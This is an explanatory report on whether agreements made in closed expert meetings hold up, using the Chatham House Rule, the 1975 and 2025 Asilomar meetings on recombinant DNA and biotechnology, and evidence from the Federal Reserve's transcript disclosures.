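# Whether Agreements Reached in Closed Expert Meetings Hold Up Among Governments, Constituencies and Publics

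## What a closed expert meeting is and what survival would mean

A closed expert meeting is an invitation-only gathering whose organisers withhold some or all of the discussion from outsiders. Scientists worried about nuclear weapons met this way from the 1950s, biologists worried about genetic engineering did so in the 1970s, and people who build and study artificial intelligence do so now. Experts at these meetings can agree on limits to a risky technology, but they can seldom impose them. For the limits to hold, colleagues who did not attend have to follow them, governments or funders have to adopt them, and the people exposed to the risk have to tolerate them.

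In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), nevertheless voted 5–4 to pause some of this research. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written by activists who wanted a far wider ban, reports that the three-month "good faith" moratorium covered only experiments that needed the two highest grades of laboratory containment. Both universities continued work that federal guidelines classed as less dangerous. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the council later extended the pause by another three months.

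Five days before the vote, Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who had chaired the Asilomar meeting, wrote to the mayor and council (Berg, 1976). He introduced himself as a pioneer of the technique and a leader among the first scientists to worry about it in public. Hardly anyone had a better claim to speak for the Asilomar agreement, yet rules that satisfied almost everybody at the meeting did not satisfy five of the nine city councillors. This is hard to explain partly because "closed", "consensus" and "survive" each have several meanings, and an agreement can do well on one and badly on another.

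### Four kinds of closure

A meeting may be closed because its organisers restrict the guest list, bar people from attributing remarks, leave the proceedings unpublished, or conceal that the meeting is happening. They can do any one of these without the others.

Asilomar had a closed guest list and closed proceedings, but the meeting was publicly known and its speakers were not anonymous. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, explained that they had limited attendance to get the "most frank and searching analysis" of the risks. They taped the sessions but proposed that nobody copy or distribute the tapes, because they had promised participants that the recordings were only for the archive. Berg's earlier committee had publicly called for the meeting seven months beforehand. Journalists sat through the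 sessions after agreeing to file no copy until the end, and then reported who had said what. Fredrickson (1991), a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research, describes this arrangement in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

Each kind of closure deprives outsiders of something different. People who are not invited cannot object before the decision is made. Readers of an anonymous summary can weigh the arguments but cannot tell which came from someone with money or a career at stake. If the organisers publish no proceedings, outsiders have only the final text and whatever participants choose to recount. People who do not know that a meeting took place cannot ask about it.

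Journalists and critics often use the word "secretive" for all of these without distinguishing between them. They regularly apply it to the Bilderberg Meeting, an annual conference of political and business leaders from Europe and North America. Yet its organisers announced their April 2026 meeting in Washington and listed 128 participants from 23 countries. They do not disclose the discussion, in particular who said what.

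### The Chatham House Rule

The best-known way to partly close a meeting is the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it or who attended. The Royal Institute of International Affairs, based at Chatham House in London, devised the Rule in 1927 and revised it in 1992 and 2002.

In Chatham House's current wording, the Rule applies to "a meeting, or part thereof". Participants "are free to use the information received", and the only restriction is that they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of any speaker or other participant.

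The Chatham House Rule used to be stricter. The version on the Chatham House website in March 2001 also barred participants from mentioning that their information came from a meeting of the Institute, which came close to concealing the meeting itself (Chatham House, 2001). That clause is not in today's text, presumably because the 2002 revision removed it, so participants can now say that an idea came from a particular meeting under the Rule.

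The Chatham House Rule lets participants repeat what was said in a meeting but not who said it, though people who have not read it tend to think it imposes silence. ICRC's *Rules of the discussion* (2022), a guidance sheet that the International Committee of the Red Cross gave participants at a cybersecurity symposium in Luxembourg, allowed them to publish the content of the sessions, comment on it and post about it on social media. The organisers supplied a hashtag. Participants could not link a remark to a person, or to that person's organisation, nationality or religion, unless the person had clearly consented. RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a page for guests of the American research institute Resources for the Future, says that the people who were there are confidential, "but not what they said".

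The Rule is somewhat flexible. According to a set of questions and answers reproduced in the Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024), organisers sometimes need to name speakers to publicise an event, but they may not circulate a list of participants beyond those taking part. Bilderberg also uses the Rule but publishes its list, so an outsider who knows that a meeting invoked the Rule cannot tell from that alone exactly how much its organisers withheld.

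Chatham House's *Code of conduct* distinguishes three settings. On the record, a listener may quote the source by name. Under the Chatham House Rule, a listener may use the information without naming the source. Off the record, nobody may publish the information, so anyone who wants the content itself kept confidential has to ask for this setting rather than the Rule. Chatham House holds most of its own events on the record and uses the Rule for only a small proportion.

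Enforcement is weak. Chatham House can warn or expel members who break the Rule and bar visitors who do so from returning, but it takes no responsibility for events that other organisations host. Many of those organisations have no way to penalise a breach, so, as Chatham House conceded in 2001, they depend on people seeing the Rule as "morally binding".

A group that meets under the Rule may publish the full text of its agreement, but it may not name the people who agreed without their consent. If the names are withheld, outsiders cannot check whether the critics of a technology were in the room or only its developers. The Rule also does not oblige anyone to keep to the agreement. It covers only what participants may say about the meeting, so a participant could follow it fully while ignoring every limit the group had settled on.

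### Consensus, constituencies and the public

Consensus here means agreement that no participant opposes, or that too few oppose to block. At Asilomar, the participants voted on a provisional statement by show of hands, and Fredrickson relays a count of about four against. The organisers called the acceptance of their recommendations "nearly unanimous", which is numerically fair, but two of the opponents were James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and Joshua Lederberg, a founder of bacterial genetics.

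Whether four such hands prevent a consensus depends on the definition. According to *Paragraph on "Consensus"* (Hill, 2015), a chair in United Nations practice proposes a text and declares consensus if nobody formally objects, so a single objector can prevent it. The international standards bodies allow some objections. *Consensus* (2013), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, requires "the absence of sustained opposition" to substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, but adds that the process should also try to take account of all parties.

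The phrase about the interests concerned matters for closed meetings because standards bodies count opposition among those with a stake, while the organisers of a private conference can count it only among those they invited. A show of hands may establish consensus in the room without showing whether the wider set of interests would have objected. This report uses "consensus" in the narrower sense of agreement in the room from here on, because that sense leaves the wider question open.

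A constituency is a group to which a participant answers, such as a government, a profession, a company, a union or an electorate. A. M. Chakrabarty came to Asilomar as a biologist and worked for the General Electric Company, which had an interest in the rules he helped to write. Organisers often try to loosen such ties. The Pugwash conferences have brought scientists from rival countries together since 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons and other dangers. Their basic rule, according to the Canadian Pugwash Group's *Forums and Conferences*, is that people take part "in their private capacity". This lets a physicist say things that a government delegate could not, but the physicist's agreement does not commit any government, and the physicist still has the same employer after the meeting.

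Here, "the public" means the people affected by a decision who had no representative in the meeting. For the Asilomar agreement, this included the Cambridge residents who lived near the Harvard and MIT laboratories. A university biologist who missed the conference belonged instead to a constituency that was well represented there. A public can also become a constituency, as residents do when their city council takes up the question and councillors represent them.

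Legitimacy needs two definitions because writers switch between claims about what people think and claims about what they ought to think. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the right body made the decision properly and that they should accept the result even if they dislike it. For example, a Cambridge resident who wanted a total ban on the research might accept a decision to allow it because a panel of fellow citizens had studied the matter first.

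Normative legitimacy is whether a decision deserves acceptance, regardless of what anyone believes about it. The activists of Science for the People appealed to it in an open letter to the Asilomar participants, quoted by Fredrickson, which declared that decisions about the research "must not be made without public participation". If they were right, they would have been right even if every resident of Cambridge had been happy to leave the decisions to the biologists. A survey can measure perceived legitimacy, but judging normative legitimacy requires an argument, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about it. A decision can also have either kind of legitimacy without the other, since a polished campaign can win trust for a bad decision and people can be suspicious of a careful one.

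### Four tests of survival

Someone who says an agreement "held up" is making at least four separate claims. The table gives each claim a short name and lists the evidence that would support it and the evidence that might mislead.

| Test | What counts as passing | What can look like passing |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Participants do what they agreed to do, including when it costs them something | Nobody has yet had a reason or an opportunity to break the agreement |
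| Adoption | A government, funder, company or professional body turns the terms into its own rules | Officials praise the meeting, or cite it for a decision they had already taken |
| Acceptance | Affected publics know about the decision and are willing to live with it | Affected publics have never heard of it |
| Durability | The agreement still guides conduct after the science, the money or the politics has changed | The text remains on the books and nobody follows it |

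The Asilomar agreement passed the test of adoption almost immediately. The day after the meeting ended, a new NIH advisory committee held its first session and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Sixteen months later, the agreement failed the test of acceptance in Cambridge. The quick adoption may have contributed to that failure, because it left people outside the profession no time to comment before the rules took effect.

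The failure in Cambridge was not final either. In February 1977 the city council rejected the mayor's amendment for a complete ban, ratified the recommendations of a citizens' panel and let the research continue under special guidelines, as Dalton reported the next day in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The vote seems better described as the city accepting its own agreement, which happened to allow much of the same work, than as late acceptance of the Asilomar agreement, because the councillors were approving the work of a local panel.

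Durability requires the most judgement of the four. Fredrickson dates the first substantive relaxation of the Asilomar rules to the end of 1978 and could still find elements of the original consensus in the NIH guidelines in 1991. Relaxing a rule is not necessarily a failure. The participants knew little about the hazards when they wrote the rules, and by 1977 further study had led scientists to dismiss one of the main fears, that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* might become a dangerous germ. Loosening a rule because the evidence has changed differs from dropping it because a competitor has moved ahead, and dates alone do not show which happened.

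### Two limits on the evidence

People remember famous meetings because something came of them. Experts have presumably held many other private meetings that produced a sensible text but led to nothing, and nobody writes their history. A reader who commented on *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that picking Pugwash because it was among the most successful unofficial dialogues would be "selecting on the dependent variable", that is, choosing a case for the outcome one wants to explain. The reader thought that a single case could still be useful for working out mechanisms. That seems the right way to treat Asilomar and Pugwash, which can show how an expert agreement gets into policy but are nearly useless for estimating how often that happens.

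A meeting's fame also affects the accounts written about it. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, an essay in *Science*, calls Asilomar "near-mythic" and says its legacy lies more in the approach to scientific self-regulation that it crystallised than in any specific rule. Scientists who cite the meeting today are often arguing that they should govern themselves, which gives them a reason to remember it as a success. Fredrickson was also closely involved, since he led the agency that had to turn the agreement into working guidelines.

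The other limit is that private meetings leave few records. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, found that the private nature of the conferences, the organisation's complicated structure and the lack of an institutional archive had hampered historical research on Pugwash. The Chatham House Rule can make a historian's work harder still, because careful note-takers leave out names. RFF, for instance, keeps speakers' identities and affiliations out of its notes of confidential meetings. Such notes may record an argument in full without showing who made it or whether it changed anyone's mind.

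Missing records can hide success as well as failure. An official may adopt an idea from a private meeting without ever saying where it came from, so no archive will show the meeting's influence. Participants may also sincerely credit themselves with a policy that would have been adopted anyway. Records are imperfect even when organisers took care over them. Asilomar was tape-recorded and attended by the press, yet Berg and colleagues counted 21 representatives of the news media among the participants, while Fredrickson lists 16.

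## Who is invited and what may be discussed: Asilomar, 1975

The people who plan a closed meeting settle much of its outcome before anyone arrives. Their choice of guests determines whose knowledge and objections the group will hear, and their agenda limits what the final text can cover. At Asilomar, Paul Berg and a few colleagues largely chose the guests and set the agenda. The concern that led to the meeting began with an experiment in Berg's own laboratory, which helps explain their choices.

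### From one experiment to a moratorium

Biologists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. To copy the result, they usually attach it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they divide, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. A flask of bacteria can then produce huge numbers of copies of a gene from a toad or a fruit fly. In the 1970s the bacterium was nearly always *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut.

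Berg's group planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A graduate student, Janet Mertz, was going to put the combined molecule into *E. coli*. In June 1971 she described the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), she told the class that "we were almost on the verge of genetic engineering". Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, fearing that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer among people. Berg dismissed the objection at first, then consulted colleagues. By the autumn he had put off the *E. coli* step, which Mertz had already told him she would not go on with.

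Berg faced a different kind of objection that summer at a school for young scientists in Erice, Sicily. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, quotes the journalist John Lear's account of an evening when about eighty people drank beer and argued until midnight. The young Europeans, with Nazi Germany in mind, wanted to discuss whether anyone should manipulate heredity at all. Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards, and over the next four years the organised discussion came to centre on them.

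The question of safety became urgent in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal summer meeting for researchers. Herbert Boyer, a biochemist from San Francisco, described an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which will join to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Two listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, Fredrickson reports, the participants who had not yet gone home decided in about half an hour to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government. They also agreed to publish the letter.

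The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six other scientists at MIT for a day in April 1974. Their conclusions appeared that July as the "Berg letter" (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). The signatories asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed this moratorium. The signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international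 meeting of "involved scientists" early the next year.

Those two words largely determined the guest list. There had already been trouble over who counted as involved. The seven who met at MIT included no plasmid specialist. When Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist whose plasmid work the halt might restrict, learned this, he threatened to publish his own letter and asked Boyer to join him. Berg invited both to sign the group's letter, which came out with eleven names. The story, which Fredrickson takes from Lear, suggests that even close colleagues were unwilling to accept limits drawn up without them.

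### Who came

Berg took suggestions on whom to invite to Asilomar but made the final list himself. In their report to the Academy, Berg and colleagues give three grounds for an invitation: a session chair had chosen the person, the person was doing or considering recombinant DNA research, or the person had special knowledge of the hazards. The organisers did not seek official representatives of any agency or scientific body. They counted 83 participants from American institutions and 51 from abroad, not including the press.

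Most participants were molecular biologists. According to *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, a German history of the controversy by Leber (2025), geneticists, biochemists, virologists and embryologists made up much of the rest, and there were also three lawyers and one medical ethicist. Fredrickson's list of participants includes scientists from the drug companies Merck and Searle and from General Electric, but nobody from a trade union, an environmental group or a city government. Neither Mertz nor Pollack is on it, though her plan and his telephone call had started the process.

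On the first day the participants noticed many press microphones. After some discussion, they let reporters record the sessions to help with their writing, but not for broadcast. The organisers were also making an archive tape, which any speaker could have asked them to stop, but none did.

Three working groups drafted proposals for the meeting to discuss: one on plasmids and the viruses that infect bacteria, one on animal viruses, and one on DNA from animals and other complex organisms. When the plasmid group presented its report, Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked which of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they probably all had too little experience. Anderson later described the participants as "a bunch of innocents abroad". Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the absence of ecologists.

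These complaints are telling because they concern the question the organisers had chosen to ask, which was whether an altered bacterium could survive outside the laboratory and make people ill. That question is about infection and ecology, and the list had too few people who studied either. The organisers more or less conceded this afterwards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) said that molecular biologists did not generally do the experiments that would settle the matter and would need to work with groups that did.

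### Why grading the risks helped

By the second day the participants disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, called for an end to the moratorium without the categories of restriction that the plasmid group wanted, and Singer demanded to know what had changed in six months. The animal virus group was also divided. All but one of its members thought that existing rules for cancer viruses would mostly be enough, while Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, wrote a minority report asking for safer carrier organisms first. A vote on whether the research was safe would probably not have produced agreement.

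The organisers instead proposed that laboratories match their precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Some precautions were physical, meaning barriers and working habits that keep organisms from escaping. The 1975 statement set out four levels of containment, which correspond roughly to the four that the NIH later labelled P1 to P4.

| 1975 level | NIH label | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
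|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | P1 | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low risk | P2 | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, entry for staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates fine spray |
| Moderate risk | P3 | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure low enough that air flows inwards |
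| High risk | P4 | Work that could produce a severe disease or ecological disruption | Airlocks, a change of clothes, showers on leaving, treatment of all air and waste |

The other kind of precaution was biological containment, which means weakening the organism so that it cannot live outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a geneticist from Cambridge, England, and one of the organisers, led a session on it, and several participants then worked late into the night to design a safer carrier virus. Time's *Doomsday* described the aim as *E. coli* so weakened that it would die almost at once if it escaped. The published statement required weakened hosts for moderate-risk work and rigorously tested ones for high-risk work. It also deferred a few experiments, including those using DNA from highly dangerous germs or genes for toxins.

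A graded scheme suited a divided meeting because the participants did not have to agree on how large the risk was. The organisers acknowledged that assessments might differ, and asked participants to agree only that precautions should increase with the estimated risk. Nearly everyone would be permitted to do some work. The ratings were also provisional, so participants who doubted the danger could expect them to fall, while those who were more worried could expect them to rise if evidence showed the risk was greater.

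Biological containment had the further advantage of turning part of the safety problem into a genetics problem, and the participants were good at genetics. The working group on complex organisms had put experiments with random fragments of animal DNA in its highest hazard class, to the dismay of researchers who had no access to the few high-containment laboratories. The published statement allowed such work with mammalian DNA in a moderate-risk laboratory, provided that the researchers used weakened hosts. This looks like a trade of physical containment for biological containment, although the organisers did not yet have the weakened strains and only expected them "in the near future". The dispute over risk continued as an argument about which experiment belonged at which level, and it lasted until the final hour.

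### The last morning and the text that followed

On the last evening a panel of lawyers spoke about regulation and about who would pay if somebody fell ill. One, Roger Dworkin, suggested that even the secretary of labor might gain authority over the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. The organisers stayed up writing a provisional statement, and the participants received it in the morning with a noon deadline.

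Someone asked whether the meeting would vote on each paragraph of the statement. Berg said he preferred something more informal, but Brenner soon forced a show of hands on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." It passed overwhelmingly. More votes followed on details. One man shouted that the organisers had "prostituted" his group's careful report. As the lunch bell rang, Berg put the whole statement to a vote. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording.

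Cohen joined Watson and Lederberg in voting against, and both Kourilsky and Waclaw Szybalski, a geneticist from Wisconsin, later said that they had voted no. That makes five no votes, one more than the rough count in the room. Not every yes vote meant full support. Anderson, who thought the meeting badly qualified for its task, told Fredrickson that he had voted in favour because he had lacked the time to consider everything and so "couldn't be completely negative".

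The participants did not vote on the published text either. They agreed that the organisers would redraft the statement in light of the votes and any later comments. The five organisers did so, and left out a section on monitoring compliance that the participants had never discussed. Berg and colleagues describe this openly in their report. The participants' consensus therefore covered the principles and a draft, while the five organisers and the Academy's reviewers determined the exact wording.

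The NIH committee that had adopted the draft as interim rules then spent more than a year turning it into detailed guidelines, which the NIH issued on 23 June 1976. This stage was much more open than Asilomar. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who later served on the committee, recalls in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the committee met in public and that the NIH held a public review of the draft. Scientists also had a practical reason to comply, since the government paid for most of the research and those who ignored the guidelines could lose their grants. Walters thinks the main flaw was that the 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revising them, although the Asilomar statement had called for continual reassessment.

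### What the organisers left out

David Baltimore, an MIT biologist and one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of weapons. He said that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but that the meeting was not designed to deal with it. The plasmid group had just proposed that the final statement call for a treaty banning the military use of altered microorganisms. In the last session, Cobb reports, some participants tried repeatedly to add that certain experiments should never take place, and Berg and Baltimore resisted. Baltimore explained that the meeting had split over whether this was a practical question or a philosophical one about "rights of free inquiry". Berg then proposed writing that no containment available at the time would be enough for some experiments, and almost everyone accepted this. The published statement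 contains a similar sentence but does not mention weapons.

Matthew Meselson might have pressed the point. He had isolated the first restriction enzyme, the kind of tool that made the research possible, and had helped persuade President Nixon to give up the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Cobb found no sign in Meselson's or Berg's papers that anyone had considered inviting Meselson. The Soviet Union had by then started a secret weapons programme that used recombinant DNA.

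The organisers put "ethical and legal concerns" on the programme, but the legal part took up most of the time. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), a campaigning news site critical of genetic engineering, wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends" and excluded intervention in human genes. Such intervention was already widely discussed "by layman and scientists alike", according to a 1973 medical magazine cited in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a comparison of the American and German debates.

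The published statement contained one sentence on commercial use, a caution that large-scale applications might cause problems in the longer term. Yet Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic techniques, which Cohen and Boyer had developed, in November 1974, three months before the meeting. Yi reports that Berg knew of the effort. Cohen and Boyer both gave talks at Asilomar on the first evening.

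Laboratory staff and nearby residents appear in the statement as people to protect. The organisers wanted lead researchers to warn their staff of hazards before an experiment, and wanted regular health checks. But technicians had no representative at the meeting, and Brenner recalled that "pretty old people" did the real talking while the graduate students kept quiet. Nobody spoke for residents either, which mattered in Cambridge the following year.

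The organisers were not responsible for every absence. Berg invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist and member of Science for the People, who did not come. Another member, Jonathan King, said that inviting a single left-winger among 150 other people would have been "a set-up". His objection was reasonable, since a lone critic could have made the meeting look balanced without any chance of changing a vote. Science for the People sent its open letter instead, and Brenner said that most people read it and threw it away.

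Niels Jerne, a Danish immunologist who opposed regulation, was also absent. He had joined the organising committee but took no part in its work. He told Berg that he had been ill, but a colleague remembered him saying that "the whole damn thing was wrong". Cobb suggests that Jerne's presence might have strengthened Watson and Lederberg's position and made agreement harder. Asilomar came close to unanimity partly because people from both ends of the debate were absent.

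### Whether the narrow agenda was justified

The best defence of the agenda is that the participants had three and a half days and could change laboratory practice through their own conduct. They could not abolish biological weapons, and they were unlikely to settle a dispute about the freedom of science in that time. A federal committee was ready to use whatever they produced. Sheldon Krimsky, a critic and historian of the controversy, suggested that the organisers could have asked health organisations for nominations, invited papers openly, and sought out environmental and workplace-safety groups. According to Fredrickson, Krimsky also admitted that the organisers would then have risked losing control of the issues.

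The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments had agreed in 1972, also dealt with the weapons question. It came into force a month after Asilomar. Baltimore learned from an American arms-control official that it already covered new kinds of weapon, and in 1980 the treaty's members took the position that these included weapons made with recombinant DNA. A defender of the organisers could say that they left the matter to the people with authority over it. The treaty achieved little against the Soviet programme, but a paragraph from 150 biologists would hardly have achieved more.

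The members of Science for the People who signed the open letter worked at Harvard, MIT and Boston University. Several were molecular biologists or bacterial geneticists, and they understood the science. They wrote that they did not believe their own profession "capable of wisely regulating this development alone", and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a larger part in the decision. Hurlbut makes a related criticism with fifty years' hindsight, and Yi places him among those who find the meeting too technocratic. In essence, these critics argue that once the organisers had defined the problem as the accidental escape of organisms, molecular biologists looked like the obvious people to solve it, and their success then became an argument for letting scientists define the next problem.

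This criticism seems right only about the decision to resume research. Precautions for a given experiment are largely a technical matter, and a specialist meeting was a reasonable place to draft them, even with too few specialists in infection. But the participants also voted that "the pause is over". Nobody could estimate the risks of the research, and whether to resume it depended on how much danger other people should bear for the sake of the benefits. Expertise in plasmids does not settle that question. Daniel Singer, the lawyer who organised the legal panel, had made a similar point to the participants the evening before. He said that the benefits and risks were social as well as scientific, and that the public that paid for the research would have to have a say.

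### The 2025 meeting

Fifty years later, in February 2025, organisers brought more than 300 people to the same conference centre for a summit called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". They corrected many of the omissions of 1975 by including policymakers, people from industry, artists and representatives of civil society as well as researchers, according to the Global Young Academy's *GYA Executive Committee members revisit the "Spirit of Asilomar"*. Some gaps remained, and a sympathetic participant from ISAAA AfriCenter, which works on crop biotechnology, felt privileged to be "among the few Africans" there.

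The agenda was wider as well. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), a comparison of the two meetings, lists five themes:

- research on pathogens and biological weapons
- artificial intelligence and biotechnology
- synthetic cells and "mirror life", meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules
- the use of engineered organisms outside conventional containment
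- the future of biotechnology in general

On the first morning in 1975, Baltimore had ruled out discussion of biological weapons, but they were now among the main topics. There was also a track on Indigenous biotechnologies, whose members produced a statement that *A Statement of Shared Stewardship* (Lee, Chen and Kong, 2025) describes as jointly created.

The summit produced 27 texts called "entreaties" rather than an agreement. Participants revised them afterwards and could choose to sign them. An entreaty needed at least 30 named authors or endorsers to be published, according to *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* in Rice Magazine, which comes from the university that helped organise the event. That was about a tenth of those present, so an entreaty could be published even if most participants disagreed with it. One participant, writing for NC State, said that what emerged "was not consensus",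 but valued the experience for other reasons.

The wider guest list and agenda in 2025 probably made consensus harder to reach, but the two meetings also had different tasks. In 1975 a moratorium was in force, researchers were impatient for it to end, and a federal committee was waiting for a text. The participants in 2025 had no comparable decision to make. Without a deadline or an obvious recipient, even a meeting of 150 molecular biologists might have produced separate papers instead of a consensus.

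The broader invitations did not satisfy the critics. By the time the summit opened, 49 organisations and 41 individuals had signed a statement disputing the democratic legitimacy of any conclusions it might reach (Center for Genetics and Society, 2025). The signatories argued that technologies such as genetic engineering and virological research now carried "existential threats to health, the environment, the economy and human society". CBAN (2025), a Canadian biotechnology campaign network, called the summit a "closed-door event of screened participants" geared to those who stood to gain from the technology. It feared that the organisers would use the appearance of open discussion to give unrestricted research "a green light". The French group Inf'OGM acknowledged that the 300 participants included journalists, artists and non-governmental organisations, but still described the meeting as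 closed because the organisers had selected them.

The organisers' published aims were more modest than these critics feared. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* presents the entreaties as a reference for scholars, policymakers and the public, and the university's library has made them available. A reference collection binds nobody, and 27 texts with different signatories are hard to present as the united view of scientists. In *On Trust*, an entreaty from the summit, Kong (2025) wrote warmly of some 300 participants forming "our own collective bubble" to work and build fellowship.

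Publishing the results does not answer the objection about selection, and inviting more kinds of people answers it only partly, because the organisers still chose which artists and campaigners came. To answer it fully, they would have had to let outside groups choose some of the participants, much as Krimsky had suggested for 1975, and accept that some of those guests might argue against the research.

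## What closed doors do to the discussion and to the wording

Organisers usually defend closed meetings by arguing that privacy improves the discussion, as Berg and his colleagues did at Asilomar. Political theorists have long disagreed about whether it does. Economists could test part of the claim because, in 1993, members of the US Federal Open Market Committee learned that the public would eventually read what they had said in private.

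### Arguments for and against privacy

The political theorist Jon Elster compared two assemblies that wrote constitutions. The delegates in Philadelphia in 1787 met in secret, while those in Paris from 1789 debated in front of noisy galleries. Elster thought secrecy made for better discussion, since a delegate could drop a position without anyone outside knowing he had held it. James Madison, a Philadelphia delegate, later said the convention would never have adopted a constitution if it had debated in public.

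Simone Chambers, another political theorist, added that a large audience makes the arguments worse, as speakers start to flatter their listeners and protect their own image. David Stasavage, a political scientist, was more concerned with constituencies. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) summarises his model, in which representatives want to seem loyal to the people they answer to, so they posture when those people can watch, proposing whatever their own side likes best.

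Elster and Chambers both also saw drawbacks to privacy. People who argue in public have to present their interests as the common good, and may then have to live up to what they said, which Elster called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". In private they can just bargain. A closed group that shares an interest may also accept weak reasons that an outsider would have challenged. Suppose an engineer from an AI company tells a closed meeting that a proposed safety test would cost too much. Privacy makes it easier for her to admit that nobody at the company has worked out the cost, but it also keeps out the people most likely to ask for the figure.

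Pitseys, in *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, draws on his time as a political adviser during the Belgian constitutional negotiations of 2010–2011. He accepts that publicity can damage a discussion, but thinks each kind of damage can also occur in private, where negotiators may still conform or bargain. He also objects that if better discussion is meant to justify secrecy, somebody has to judge whether the discussion was better, and he argues that citizens could not reasonably leave this to the negotiating parties.

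In *Open versus Closed Deliberation*, Kogelmann (2021) tries to keep the benefits of secrecy without the drawbacks. He argues that legislators should deliberate behind closed doors, provided that outsiders can hold the secret body to account and that its members are chosen through a particular procedure. Asilomar partly met the first condition, because the NIH committee that turned the draft into guidelines worked in public. It did badly on the second, because Berg made the final guest list himself.

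### What happened at the Federal Reserve

From the 1970s, staff of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, taped its meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the staff had kept typed transcripts all along. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", but the committee soon agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended this to future meetings.

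Researchers can therefore compare what the members said afterwards with what they said when they thought nobody outside would find out. Such comparisons are rarely possible, because most private meetings leave no transcript.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use the change as an experiment. They studied 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, using a record of whether each member had spoken against Greenspan's proposed interest rate, whatever the member's later vote. Members voiced less disagreement once they knew about the transcripts. According to the working-paper version by Meade and Stasavage (2004), this was true both of the current rate and of the "bias", the committee's signal about its next move. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, give the counts from the same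 data, leaving out 1993 itself:

| Voting members only | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 32 | 32 |
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Disagreements voiced in discussion | 48 (15%) | 27 (8%) |
| of which by governors | 17 | 5 |
| of which by regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 (11%) | 13 (4%) |

A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that interest rates were easier to agree on after 1993. Swank and colleagues looked for signs of this by counting the meetings at which the committee departed from the direction it had signalled. They found five in the earlier period and eight in the later one, which suggests that decisions had not become more routine, although the measure is rough.

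Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, studied how members spoke as well as whether they disagreed. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used a program that groups words into topics to estimate what each speaker was talking about. They analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. Members first gave prepared views on the economy, then discussed what to do about interest rates. Greenspan usually opened the second part by stating his own preference.

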